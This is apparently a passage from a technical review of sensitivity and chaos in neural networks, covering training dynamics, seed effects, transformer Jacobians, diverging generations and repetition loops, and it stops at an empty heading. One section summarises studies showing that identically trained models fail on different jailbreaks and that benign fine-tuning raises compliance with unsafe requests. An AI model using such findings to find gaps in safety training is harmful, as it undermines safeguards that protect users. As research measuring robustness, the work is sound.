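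Herrmann, Granz and Landgraf (2022), in *Chaotic Dynamics are Intrinsic to Neural Network Training with SGD*, do report positive Lyapunov exponents at the start of training for small networks that classify images of digits and clothing. The exponents fell towards zero as training went on. Most of the local growth came from directions of negative curvature, since curvature above 2/η was rare. When the researchers removed the negative-curvature directions from the updates, the networks learned much less, so learning may require some sensitivity. Later in training, the distance between a network and its altered copy followed a curve of the form √(at² + bt), which combines a steady drift with a random walk. The distance was still growing after accuracy had levelled off.

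Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaos in the training of artificial neural networks*, trained a network with one hidden layer on handwritten digits using unusually large step sizes. At a step size of 10, changes of up to 10⁻⁸ in each weight grew exponentially for about 30 updates and then levelled off. The average exponent was about 0.68 per update, which multiplies a change by roughly 700 million over 30 updates. At small step sizes, the changes did not grow exponentially. Training reached 90% accuracy fastest at a step size of about 7.5, where changes grew exponentially from almost every starting point.

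These results conflict less than they appear to. An exponent describes how a difference changes while it is still tiny. A burst of growth lasting 30 updates would take up about 0.1% of a run as long as Kwok and colleagues' runs, and most of such a run takes place after the difference has stopped being tiny. Herrmann and colleagues' exponents near zero and Farid's nearly neutral factors also fit rapid early growth followed by slow drift. But the step sizes and networks differ, and Kwok and colleagues leave open what drives the growth they measured.

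These results don't establish that ordinary training is chaotic in the strict sense. Herrmann and colleagues use "chaotic" to mean only sensitive to the starting point, and the growth that Jiménez-González and colleagues measured is transient.

### Equal scores, different answers

Repeated training runs of a language model can produce similar scores even when the models' answers differ. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The runs used the same text but different seeds for the starting weights and the order of the data. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds, except in two runs of the largest model in which the loss had spiked.

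Van der Wal and colleagues found only moderate agreement on individual answers, with Cohen's κ values of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On questions with four equally popular options, that would mean giving the same answer about 62% of the time. These small models often guess, so the figure may not carry over to larger ones.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, tracked the next-token probabilities of five training runs per model size from the same collection. The runs became more alike until about update 256, while they learned how common each token is overall. They then moved apart until about update 2,000, as they began to use context. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest did not. The models' predictions improved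 on average throughout, even while the runs were moving apart. The final differences were largest for rare tokens and for nouns, verbs and adjectives, and smallest for common function words.

Differences between runs also affect safety. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took 75 models with a billion weights each, spanning 25 collections of training text, and trained two copies of each on the same safety examples in different orders. They measured how often each of the resulting 150 models failed to refuse each of about 3,200 disguised harmful requests. The table shows how closely two models' failure rates matched, after a correction for sampling noise.

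| What the two models share | Correlation of failure rates across requests |
|---|---|
| The same pre-training run | 0.984 |
| The same text, starting weights and data order, in separate runs | 0.844 |
| The same text, with a new seed | 0.811 |
| Neither the text nor the run | 0.779 |

The figure of 0.844 comes from one collection of text, on which models with new seeds correlated at 0.814. Repeating a run from the same seed therefore changed its pattern of failures almost as much as choosing a new seed. Two of the repeats used the same hardware and software and differed only through tiny variations in the processors' calculations, yet they correlated at just 0.851. The single-weight experiments would lead one to expect this kind of result, which here appears in the models' behaviour.

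Safety training can still give different levels of safety despite the correlation of 0.984. The correlation compares which requests succeed, and it stays high even if one model fails more often on all of them. Chang and colleagues attribute about 49% of the variation in overall failure rate between models to the text, 32% to the pre-training run and 19% to the order of examples in safety training, with wide margins of error.

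Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on harmless instructions. They repeated each run with five random seeds and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each resulting model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the share ranged from 73% to 82% depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests. Some of that spread may come from random sampling of the answers. Fine-tuning raised the share well above that of the original model in every case, whatever the seed.

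## How a trained network stretches and shrinks input differences

Training makes a network more sensitive to some small input differences than to others. A trained classifier tends to shrink small changes to a clear example of a class and stretch small changes to a borderline one. Training also makes individual transformer layers stretch differences much more strongly, but it increases the stretching across the whole network far less.

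### Ridges along decision boundaries

Storm and colleagues mapped the finite-time Lyapunov exponent of trained classifiers across their inputs. In the simplest task, small tanh networks learned to tell points in the plane inside a circle from those outside it, with at least 98% accuracy. Large positive exponents formed a ridge along the circle, which is the decision boundary. In the deeper networks, the direction of greatest stretching ran straight across the ridge, so a small step across the boundary changes the output much more than an equally small step along it.

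The data limit how high the ridge gets. If the nearest training points on either side of the boundary are 0.01 apart, the output has to change from −1 to 1 over that distance, so the network must stretch the difference about 200-fold. It can do this in 5 layers with an exponent of 1.06, or in 20 layers with an exponent of 0.26. Storm and colleagues found that the total stretch on the ridge stopped increasing once the networks were deep enough. The same total stretch gives a smaller exponent in a deeper network, so exponents are hard to compare between networks of different depths.

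Storm and colleagues also tracked the exponents during training. They initialised networks of 8 layers of 50 neurons with three different weight variances, which made the typical exponent initially negative, zero or positive. After training, the exponents were spread around zero in all three cases, because the network must have positive exponents on the ridges and negative ones elsewhere. Even when the exponents average zero, the network can still stretch or shrink differences around a particular input.

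The ridges faded as the networks became wider, and a classifier can be accurate without them. With enough neurons, even random layers spread the inputs over so many dimensions that the output weights alone can separate the classes. When Storm and colleagues trained only the output weights of a two-layer network, its error fell as the width grew, though a fully trained network still made fewer mistakes.

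Storm and colleagues used a network with 16 layers of 20 neurons that classified 98.88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST correctly. Images near the centre of a digit's cluster had very small or negative exponents, and areas with much larger exponents separated the clusters. The network made more errors on test images with larger exponents, and ten networks trained from different starting weights were also less certain about those images. When they altered a 9 step by step until the network classified it as a 4, the exponent rose as the image approached the boundary between the two digits and fell after the image crossed it.

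### When a ridge marks a boundary

*Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) finds the same ridges in networks that replace separate layers with a differential equation. But the relationship is not universal. Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026) proved in *Dynamics to decision* that it depends on the training loss and on where in the network one measures the stretching.

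Their simplest case has two equally common classes whose points form round Gaussian clouds. At a signed distance r from the boundary, an ideal classifier gives one class the probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−αr))

where α is larger when the clouds are tighter or further apart. The slope of this curve is αp(1 − p). If α is 2, the slope is 0.5 at the boundary and only 0.035 at a distance of 2, where p is 98%. The probability therefore always has a ridge at the boundary.

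The logit may not have such a ridge. If the network minimises cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, the ideal logit is αr, which has the same slope everywhere. If it minimises the squared error on targets of −1 and 1, the ideal output is tanh(αr/2), which is steepest at the boundary but gives the same decisions. Storm and colleagues used the squared error for their circle task, so the choice of loss may have contributed to the ridges they found.

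With three classes, sensitivity can even be unusually low at a boundary. Panahi and colleagues calculated that this happens when the two leading classes tie at a probability between 33.3% and 37.9% each, near the point where all three classes meet. They confirmed this in a small trained network. Elsewhere on the boundary, sensitivity peaks as usual.

Hidden layers can also stretch differences in directions that the output layer ignores. Panahi and colleagues trained a small network on two interlocking crescents of points. For 19% of the test points, the hidden layers stretched differences more at the point than at the nearest place on the boundary. Further training with a penalty on this stretching cut the share to 0.12% and barely changed accuracy, so hidden sensitivity can change a lot with little effect on the network's decisions.

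How easily a decision flips depends on the size of the logit as well as its slope. For two classes, the distance to the boundary is roughly the size of the logit divided by its slope. An input with a logit of 6 and a slope of 2 is about 3 units from the boundary. An input with a logit of 0.2 and a slope of 1 is only about 0.2 units away, so its decision is much easier to flip even though its logit is less sensitive to changes in the input.

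### Tasks that require chaos

Sensitivity away from the decision boundary serves no purpose in a classifier, but some networks have to reproduce a system that is itself sensitive, such as the weather. *Generalized Teacher Forcing for Learning Chaotic Dynamics* (2023) notes that a recurrent network that reconstructs a chaotic system must also be chaotic, with a positive largest Lyapunov exponent. If nearby states stayed together in the network but separated in the real system, the reconstruction would be wrong.

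Chaos makes recurrent networks difficult to train. Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz (2022), in *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs*, proved that a recurrent network's gradients stay bounded if it settles into a steady state or a repeating cycle, but diverge if it is chaotic. This is because the same product of Jacobians determines both the Lyapunov exponent and the effect of an early state on a later error. With an exponent of 0.1 per step, that effect grows about 500-million-fold over 200 steps.

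Several network designs guarantee stability to avoid exploding gradients, but Mikhaeil and colleagues point out that such networks cannot produce chaos. Their own method allows chaos and instead replaces the network's state, at intervals during training, with one based on the real data, which cuts the long chain of Jacobians. The right amount of sensitivity therefore depends on the task, and a network that damps every difference would model the weather poorly.

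### How the parts of a transformer treat a difference

Language models are harder to analyse than small classifiers because a difference in one token can spread to others. Jaca and colleagues calculated separate Jacobians for the transformer components of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights. They got qualitatively identical results in a model with 3.8 billion weights.

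**Feed-forward blocks**, which process each token separately, stretched input differences along their most sensitive direction in every layer. Except in the first few layers, they also magnified randomly oriented differences on average. Both effects became stronger towards the end of the network. A mean-field formula using only the sizes of the weight matrices and activations came close to the measured average in most layers. Mean-field averages can therefore still be useful after training if they use the trained network's own values.

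**Attention** turns the token vectors X into weighted averages. If A holds the attention weights and W the matrices that transform the vectors, a small change δX alters the output by

δY = (δA) X W + A (δX) W

The term A (δX) W averages the changes in the tokens. For any one token, it cannot exceed the largest of those changes multiplied by the stretch of W. The term (δA) X W arises because a small change can also shift attention to different tokens. It vanishes only if each token attends entirely to a single token, and Jaca and colleagues found that attention in the model was much more spread out. Measured over the whole text, the largest stretch was above 1 in every layer. It grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens, so making the text four times as long about doubles it.

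Normalisation counteracts this growth. It removes the part of a difference that points along the token's own vector and divides the rest by the vector's typical entry size. If earlier layers have made the vector ten times as large, normalisation divides the difference by ten times as much before it enters the next block. *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (Tomihari and Karakida, 2025) proved an upper limit on how much a normalised attention step can stretch differences, and this limit is inversely proportional to the length of the vectors. In the paper's tests with untrained attention, normalisation also stopped the stretch from growing with the number of tokens.

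**Residual connections** carry the difference past each block unchanged, including the part that normalisation removes from the block's input. The block's output can then reinforce the difference or partly cancel it.

Jaca and colleagues also followed a small but finite change to one token's vector through the complete model. The difference grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle and shrank in the last layers. They suggest that the late contraction occurs as the model's choice of next token becomes fixed. This contraction is compatible with the strong stretching measured in the late feed-forward blocks, because that measurement leaves out the normalisation in front of each block. The residual connection carries the difference forward, so the output of the late blocks must also partly cancel it for the difference to shrink.

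In the middle layers, the size of the difference was almost exactly proportional to the size of the initial change, as a Jacobian calculation predicts. But the changes were tiny, so this test does not cover replacing a whole token.

### How many directions survive

The largest stretch leaves open how many other directions a network stretches nearly as much. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined this in three open language models: Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. They calculated Jacobians for 1,000 text samples, multiplied them across layers and measured the effective rank of the product:

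effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σ σⱼ²

Here σᵢ is the stretch in the i-th direction. If a network stretches seven directions equally and erases all the others, its effective rank is 7.

Llama's last layer alone had an effective rank of about 436, out of 4,096 directions, but its 32 layers together had an effective rank of 6.7. For Gemma's 42 layers together, the figure was 5.9. OLMo's developers have published its untrained version, so Fernando and Guitchounts could check whether the narrowing comes from the architecture or from training. The effective rank of the full network was about 326 before training and about 42 afterwards, so training accounts for most of the narrowing.

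Random tests are less informative when a model is sensitive to changes in only a few directions. On average, a random change in 4,096 dimensions has only 0.17% of its squared length in any given set of seven directions. Someone who adds random noise to a token's vector could therefore conclude that the model is stable, even though a change of the same size in one of the sensitive directions would have a much larger effect.

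Fernando and Guitchounts traced much of the narrowing to a property called non-normality, in which a layer moves differences from one set of directions into another. Suppose a layer turns a difference (a, b) into (0.5a + 10b, 0.5b). Repeating this rule eventually shrinks every difference, because both its eigenvalues are 0.5, but applying it once turns (0, 1) into (10, 0.5), a tenfold stretch. When Fernando and Guitchounts removed the non-normal part of every layer in Llama but kept the eigenvalues, the effective rank of the full product rose from 7.1 to 45.4. The same change had almost no effect in the untrained OLMo.

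The non-normality was strongest in the early layers. In the late layers, the residual connection contributed a larger share of the Jacobian, so differences passed through with less rearrangement. This pattern broadly fits the early growth that Jaca and colleagues observed. However, Fernando and Guitchounts treated each token as if it were the only one in the text, so their analysis excludes redirected attention, which Jaca and colleagues identified as a source of stretching.

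### Strong layers and moderate networks

To find out how stretching develops during training, Farid measured saved versions of two small language models, Pythia-70M with 6 layers and Pythia-160M with 12. Farid reports a relative exponent for each layer:

relative exponent = ln σ − ln(length after / length before)

Here σ is the layer's largest singular value, and the lengths are those of the residual stream. Subtracting the second term leaves only the stretching that exceeds the growth of the stream. The exponent of the whole network does not include this correction. Coherence is the logarithm of the whole network's largest stretch divided by the sum of the logarithms of each layer's largest stretch. A coherence of 1 means that every layer passes its most stretched direction into the most sensitive direction of the next.

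| Measure | Pythia-70M, before → after training | Pythia-160M, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Mean relative exponent per layer | 0.75 → 2.32 | 0.59 → 2.17 |
| Exponent of the whole network | 0.87 → about 1.1 | 0.45 → 0.58 |
| Coherence | 0.67 → 0.36 | 0.52 → 0.22 |

The 12 layers of the trained Pythia-160M, with an exponent of 0.58 per layer, stretch the most sensitive direction by e^(12 × 0.58), or about 1,000. Multiplying the largest stretches of the separate layers gives e^(6.96/0.22), or about 5 × 10¹³, which is roughly 50 billion times too large. Before training, the same two calculations give about 220 and 30,000. Training therefore increased the real stretch about fivefold and the product of the layer maxima more than a billionfold.

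The product overestimates the stretch because the most stretched directions of successive layers do not line up. Fernando and Guitchounts found the same misalignment in much larger models. The overlap between one layer's strongest output directions and the next layer's most sensitive input directions was barely greater than between random directions. This was already true of OLMo before training, so training may lower the coherence mainly by strengthening the layers without aligning them.

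*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) reports a similar problem over generation steps, in a model that receives a probability-weighted blend of token vectors as its next input. Adding up the worst-case stretch of each step gives a valid upper limit on the Lyapunov exponent, but the limit is too loose to distinguish chaotic from periodic behaviour. Guarantees about input changes have the same problem if they rely on each layer's maximum stretch.

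Farid's figures also support the idea that the task limits the total stretch. Pythia-70M has about twice the exponent of Pythia-160M but half as many layers, so both stretch their most sensitive direction about 1,000-fold. But two models are too few to rule out coincidence, and the measurements used only eight prompts of 16 tokens each. Farid leaves open whether larger models behave the same way.

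### The claim that good networks sit at the edge of chaos

The idea that computation works best at the boundary between order and chaos comes from research on recurrent networks and the brain. Several groups have extended it to trained deep networks. The general claim is that training moves successful networks towards a Lyapunov exponent of zero.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2021) tested the principle in *Edge of chaos as a guiding principle for modern neural network training* on a network with a single hidden layer of 784 tanh neurons that classified pictures of clothing. They judged the phase by how the hidden layer would behave if it were applied repeatedly to its own output, although the network uses it only once. The weights started in the ordered phase and grew during training, and the loss on new images was lowest close to the edge of chaos. Weight decay, a common method for keeping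 weights small, gave the highest accuracy at the strength that held the network near that edge.

This result could be a coincidence. Many networks reach their lowest loss on new images partway through training and then begin to overfit. Because the weights grew steadily, the lowest loss had to occur at some weight variance, and in one small network on one data set, that variance could be near the edge of chaos by chance.

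The broadest evidence comes from *Critical dynamics governs deep learning* (Vock and Meisel, 2025), which examined 80 published networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. All 80 had positive exponents, and the more accurate networks tended to have exponents closer to zero. Measures of how signals and differences grow explained 32–50% of the variation in accuracy, while the number of weights and modules explained 7–20%.

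Vock and Meisel calculate the exponent by dividing the logarithm of the total stretch by the number of modules, so a deeper network has an exponent closer to zero even if its total stretch is the same. A 1,000-fold stretch gives an exponent of 0.58 over 12 modules but only 0.07 over 100. To allow for this, they also compared the total stretch, which was again smaller in the more accurate networks. But every network was on the same side of zero, so the comparison cannot establish whether zero is best or less sensitivity is always better.

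Vock and Meisel trained networks on handwritten digits with a penalty that pulled the exponent towards −0.2, 0 or 0.2, and accuracy was highest at 0. In another experiment, they repeatedly trained an image generator on its own output. Its exponents turned negative after about 25 rounds, and its images became nearly identical. With the penalty, the images stayed varied, and a digit classifier used to judge their quality scored 94.7% after 40 rounds instead of the 10% expected by chance. These results show that too much order does harm, but the experiments covered only small networks and simple images.

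For attention, the main evidence comes from Tomihari and Karakida, who studied models that solve Sudoku puzzles by applying the same attention layer repeatedly. These models fit the theory better than an ordinary transformer, in which every layer has different weights. Only models with normalisation and exponents near zero reached high accuracy. Models designed to settle into a steady state had negative exponents and did worse. The best models had slightly positive exponents of about 0.1, which multiplies a difference by about five over the 16 repetitions used in training. None of the models had feed-forward blocks, information about token positions or a restriction to earlier tokens, all of which are standard in language models.

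*PLDR-LLMs Reason At Self-Organized Criticality* (2026) links the reasoning ability of experimental language models with about 110 million weights to a near-critical state that appears at higher learning rates. However, a model trained at a lower rate, which the paper classes as below criticality, reached a much lower training loss. The paper attributes this to overfitting.

Whether ordinary language models fit the claim depends on how one measures growth. The whole-network exponents of the trained Pythia models, 0.58 and about 1.1, are clearly above zero. But Farid's figures for Pythia-160M also imply that the residual stream becomes a few hundred times longer across the layers. Relative to that length, the fastest-growing input difference grows only about fourfold, an exponent of roughly 0.1 per layer. Because the published figures are rounded, this exponent could be anywhere from nearly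 0 to 0.2. The relative measure is arguably better, since normalisation rescales the stream before each block uses it.

The question is open for larger language models. Fernando and Guitchounts examined models with up to 8 billion weights, about 50 times as many as Pythia-160M, but they report how many directions survive, not the exponent of the whole network.

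## How one changed token redirects generated text

A small change to the input leaves the generated text the same unless it changes which token the program picks. If it does, the program generates every later token from different preceding text, which can lead to a different argument or answer. Generation can also settle into a loop that small changes no longer break.

### A hidden difference followed by a jump

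Suppose two greedy runs start from almost the same prompt. At one step, the first run has logits of 7.00 for "however" and 4.00 for "and", while the second has 6.99 and 4.01. Both runs append "however", so the generated texts are still identical. The difference remains only in the vectors the model computed for earlier tokens, which attention reads again at every step. Later, the first run has logits of 5.00 for "also" and 4.99 for "so", while the second has 4.99 and 5.00. The runs now append different words, and from the next step on, the model processes two different texts.

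Jaca and colleagues observed this sequence in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the reasoning model whose components they also analysed. They gave it open-ended prompts, such as a request for a technical review of propulsion systems for interstellar travel. They added a random change with a total length between 0.00025 and 0.0005 to the prompt's token vectors, then decoded greedily. They wanted the change to be large enough to stand out from the rounding errors of 16-bit arithmetic, which can also start a divergence, but too small to alter the first generated token.

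In about 90% of the pairs, both runs chose the same tokens for a while and then diverged abruptly. During the shared stretch, the distance between their hidden states sometimes shrank. After the first different token, it rose quickly and then levelled off. When that token appeared varied widely from pair to pair. The separation looked more gradual when the researchers compared the meaning of whole sentences instead of hidden states, because a sentence combines many tokens.

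They also limited the model's attention to a window of recent tokens, and found that divergence did not steadily increase or decrease with window size. With a window of one token, the runs never diverged because nothing could carry the difference forward. With very small windows, they diverged almost immediately. With medium-sized windows, they again never diverged, because identical new tokens pushed the altered prompt out of the window. With large windows, the prompt stayed in the window and the runs diverged after a delay.

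### Near-ties between tokens

A run is easiest to redirect where the logit margin is small. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) tested this on a simulated committee in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*. Five agents, all running Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with greedy decoding, spent 20 rounds discussing which of three health-insurance systems a country should adopt, and each agent read the earlier messages. After confirming that they could replay the discussion exactly, the researchers altered the residual stream once at a chosen token, late in the network, and checked whether any of the next ten tokens changed.

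The text changed in 604 of 5,120 trials at positions with a small margin, and in none of 2,560 at positions with a large margin. One trial in eight was a control with no alteration, and the others used alterations from 0.1% to 100% of the vector's length. At 100%, the text changed in 334 of 640 small-margin trials, or 52%. In further tests with other policy questions, the text did change at a few large-margin positions, but only with the largest alteration.

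The direction of the alteration also mattered: pushing the top two logits together changed the text in 43% of trials, compared with 2.5% for equally large alterations that pushed them apart. The margin is therefore a useful warning sign, but it cannot be used alone to calculate exactly how large an alteration would change the chosen token. As with a classifier's decision boundary, that also depends on how strongly the logits respond to an alteration in a given direction.

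### Growth or waiting

Chaos requires small differences to grow exponentially, and the greedy decoding experiments do not clearly show this. Jaca and colleagues report poor exponential fits. The estimated growth rate also depends on which part of the run one measures. It can be negative before the first different token and is strongly positive just after it.

The pattern could arise without exponential growth. The altered prompt stays in the context and shifts the logits slightly at every step, so the runs may produce the same text until the top two tokens are so close that the shift changes which one is chosen. Suppose the shift can do this whenever the top two logits differ by less than 0.01, which happens at one token in 500. The runs would then diverge after about 500 tokens on average. A shift one-tenth the size would change roughly one choice in 5,000, so the runs would take about ten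 times as long to diverge.

If the difference grows exponentially, making the initial change ten times smaller would delay the first divergence by only a fixed amount, about 46 tokens for an exponent of 0.05 per token. Measuring first-divergence times over a wide range of initial changes could therefore distinguish growth from waiting. However, the main range Jaca and colleagues used spans only a factor of two, and rounding error limits how small the changes can be. Their results for medium-sized windows fit waiting better, because the difference did not sustain itself once the altered prompt had left the window. With the full context, both processes could contribute.

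Farid treats the divergence of nearby generated texts as an established measurement, but writes that nobody has yet measured the finite-time Lyapunov exponent of a language model's generation. The evidence so far supports calling greedy generation sensitive, but does not establish that it is chaotic.

### Feeding back a blend of tokens

Chaos is much easier to establish if the program never picks a token. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Timothy Jones placed a single vector x after a fixed prompt and calculated the next-token probabilities. The next vector was the average of all token vectors, weighted by those probabilities:

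xₙ₊₁ = Σᵥ pᵥ(xₙ) eᵥ

Here eᵥ is the vector of token v and pᵥ(xₙ) is the token's probability. Some experimental reasoning methods feed back such blends, although their context usually grows.

This differs from ordinary generation in that the context does not grow, no step involves a random draw, and the model receives a blend instead of one token. The "text" of such a run is only a list of the most likely token at each step. The blend passes on slight differences in the probabilities that picking a token would discard. The state is continuous and has a fixed size, so the standard definition of a Lyapunov exponent applies.

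How much a step magnifies a difference depends on how closely the tokens compete. With two tokens, a small change in the gap between their logits changes the probability p of the first token by a factor of

p(1 − p)/T

where T is the temperature. At a temperature of 1, this factor is 0.25 when the tokens are tied but only about 0.01 when one has a probability of 99%. The full Jacobian multiplies the network's own Jacobian by a similar factor that covers the whole vocabulary. Close competition between tokens thus makes blended feedback more sensitive, just as it creates forks in greedy decoding.

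Jones found positive finite-time exponents in models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. In 11 of 14 models, changing the temperature alone produced chaos. Steering, which adds a constant vector to the residual stream, made the chaotic regions larger. The most detailed tests used Qwen2.5-0.5B with 19 prompts. Depending on the prompt, 6–15% of the combinations of temperature and steering strength were chaotic, and the largest exponent was between 0.62 and 0.85 per step.

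The same model also showed period doubling. In one region, its most likely tokens repeated "The existence" in paragraph after paragraph, and the state returned to the same point every three steps. As Jones changed the steering strength, the period doubled to 6, 12, 24 and so on. The intervals between doublings shrank by a ratio that reached 4.6688, close to the 4.6692 that simple chaotic maps approach, known as Feigenbaum's constant.

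Text can be regular even when the underlying state is not. Jones found 182 chaotic settings along one line of temperatures. In 65 of them, the most likely tokens repeated exactly for 2,000 steps while their probabilities kept changing irregularly.

Chaos in this loop is also weak evidence about ordinary answers. Jones compared it with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's normally sampled answers to 4,000 multiplication problems. The model was 7.1 percentage points less accurate on prompts that made the blended loop chaotic, but this gap disappeared after adjustment for problem difficulty.

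### Repetition loops

Greedy decoding often ends in a repeated phrase. Farid ran GPT-2 and Pythia-160M on 40 prompts each for 320 tokens, and 37 runs of each model ended in a loop. Once the text repeats, a program that draws tokens at random can leave the loop only by picking another token. If the loop's token leads its closest rival by a logit gap Δ, and other tokens are negligible, the probability of leaving at that step is

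1/(1 + e^(Δ/T)) ≈ e^(−Δ/T)

where T is the temperature. The approximation is good when the gap is several times the temperature. With a gap of 2, the probability is 12% at temperature 1 but only 1.8% at temperature 0.5. This is the Arrhenius law, which also describes how heat helps molecules over an energy barrier in a chemical reaction. Over a whole cycle of the loop, the step with the smallest gap matters most at low temperatures.

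The gap changes because each repetition adds another copy of the phrase to the context, which raises the probability the model assigns to the phrase continuing.

| Measure | GPT-2 | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of a loop | 23 tokens | 22 tokens |
| Median smallest gap in the 2nd cycle | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Median smallest gap in the 6th cycle | 2.33 | 1.83 |
| Median gap at which the growth levels off | 4.2 | 3.6 |
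| Sampled texts that end in a loop at temperature 0.3 | 68% | 74% |
| Sampled texts that end in a loop at temperature 0.5 | 27% | 48% |

At temperature 0.5, the formula gives GPT-2 about a 0.9% chance of leaving the loop at the step with the smallest gap in the sixth cycle. By the twentieth cycle, the median gap is 3.63 and the chance is about 0.07%. The real chance per cycle is a few times higher because a loop usually has several exits. Farid tested the formula by calculating escape probabilities from all the logits at different temperatures. The gap inferred from those probabilities typically differed from the measured gap by 6–7%.

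Since the gap levels off, random sampling would eventually escape any of these loops, but the text might reach its length limit first. GPT-2 has an even chance of escaping within one cycle at a temperature of 0.67, and within 1,024 cycles at 0.40. Loops are also harder to escape in larger models. For an even chance of escaping within 16 cycles, a Pythia model with 70 million weights needed a temperature of 0.43, while one with a billion needed 0.64.

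Raising the temperature reduces repetition but can make the text incoherent. Farid classified sampled texts using automatic measures of repetition and of the probability another model assigned to the words. The share of GPT-2's texts classified as coherent peaked at 82% at temperature 0.8, and was below 25% at both 0.6 and 0.9. In a test with a base temperature of 0.3, a program raised the temperature only after detecting a loop. This reduced the share of texts with exact loops from 68% to 6%, but 94% of the texts were still repetitive. The repeated phrases remained in the context and kept influencing the next token.

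Newer reasoning models can get stuck without repeating themselves exactly. Farid gave Qwen3-0.6B 18 school-level maths problems, with a limit of 1,024 tokens for each. At temperature 0.2, the model never entered an exact loop but kept rewording the same step, and 13 of the 18 attempts ran out of tokens. It reached the answer in 28% of attempts at 0.2 and 61% at 0.6. With so few problems, these figures are rough.

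Whole texts can also converge. Farid cites work by Wang and colleagues (2025) in which a model repeatedly paraphrased its own output. The results settled into a cycle of two alternating versions, even though the program sampled tokens at random. Random choices can therefore change individual words without preventing the text as a whole from converging.

### Different wording and different outcomes

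Two runs can diverge in wording and still reach the same answer. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues tested which tokens affect the outcome, using GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They generated one answer, then went back to each token and replaced it with each alternative to which the model had assigned a high enough probability. From each replacement they generated a batch of continuations and recorded the final answers.

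The expected distribution of final answers at position t is then

oₜ = Σ_w p(w) oₜ,w

where p(w) is the probability of token w at that position and oₜ,w is the distribution of final answers after choosing it. Suppose one token has a probability of 90% and leads to the correct answer 80% of the time, while the alternative has a probability of 10% and leads there 10% of the time. The overall chance of a correct answer is 73%, but it jumps to 80% or drops to 10% once the program picks a token. Bigelow and colleagues call a token that changes the outcome this much a forking token.

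One of their examples was a question about an actor. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely outcome until the 34th token, after which nearly all continuations wrongly named Mia Sara. The researchers found many forking tokens, including punctuation marks and spaces, across seven types of task.

A near-tie does not by itself make a token a forking token. Many methods look for forking tokens at positions with high entropy, where the model spreads its probability over several tokens. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) points out that the options at these positions often have nearly the same meaning, such as "company" and "company's". Its method generates several continuations from each option to see whether the choice makes a difference.

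Conversely, a choice that looks trivial can matter. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) compares solutions generated by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with greedy decoding before and after an adjustment that made the model favour common tokens less. In three maths problems, the two solutions first differed where the original model chose a comma, a full stop or the word "The". Each original solution then left out a necessary quantity, such as the birthday host in a problem about a group of friends, while the adjusted model included it and got the right answer. These are selected examples. The adjustment also stayed active after the solutions first differed, so the changed token may not explain the whole difference.

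Researchers have also branched longer reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) generated a solution to each problem in a mathematics test and selected ten places to restart it, five of which followed a sharp rise in entropy from one token to the next. They generated 16 new endings from each place and concluded that sharp rises are a useful sign of real decisions, such as which method of proof to use. Restarting at random mostly rewrote local details. If the method is chosen at token 50 of a 1,000-token solution, a random restart has about a 5% chance of coming early enough to change it.

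*Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) used measures of the model's confidence to choose branching points. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, the most common tokens at these points were variables, operators and digits. On the 2024 problems, 83% of the points lay within or just after a key reasoning step, often in the middle of an equation.

*Thought Anchors* (2025) measured the effect of whole sentences on the answer more directly. It resampled a trace from each sentence onwards and compared the final answers when the new sentence had a different meaning. Sentences that planned or reconsidered an earlier step changed the distribution of answers more than sentences that recalled facts or calculated. This is consistent with the forks in the middle of equations, because low confidence in a symbol doesn't show how much the symbol affects the final answer.

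A faster test is to stop the trace after each step and force an immediate answer, as *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) does. This shows when the model's provisional answer changes, but *Thought Anchors* points out that if a solution depends on a calculation that always comes late, every answer forced before that calculation will be poor, even if an earlier sentence made the solution possible. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) instead lets the model continue from each point to a complete solution.

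Even a change in meaning may not last. *Thought Branches* (2025) found that reasoning models often reintroduce an idea after researchers remove the sentence containing it. The paper therefore counts how many times an idea has to be removed before it stays out of the reasoning trace. Comparing two runs word by word would miss this recovery, because the two runs can reach the same idea in different sentences.

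In the committee experiment, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai continued the discussion to a decision from 15 of the near-ties where their alteration had changed a token. The later text differed in all 15 cases, but the agents' recorded preferences or the decision changed in only four, including three where the final decision changed. Because the researchers selected cases that had already branched, three in 15 is not an estimate of how often a changed token alters a decision. They also did not run a matching test with a single agent, so it remains unclear whether passing messages between agents increases the effect of a changed token.

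## How rounding errors make identical runs differ

The same model often produces different text from the same prompt, even with greedy decoding, which involves no deliberate randomness. This happens because computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on how a server arranges its calculations. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token is chosen when the top candidates have nearly equal scores.

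### Why the order of addition matters

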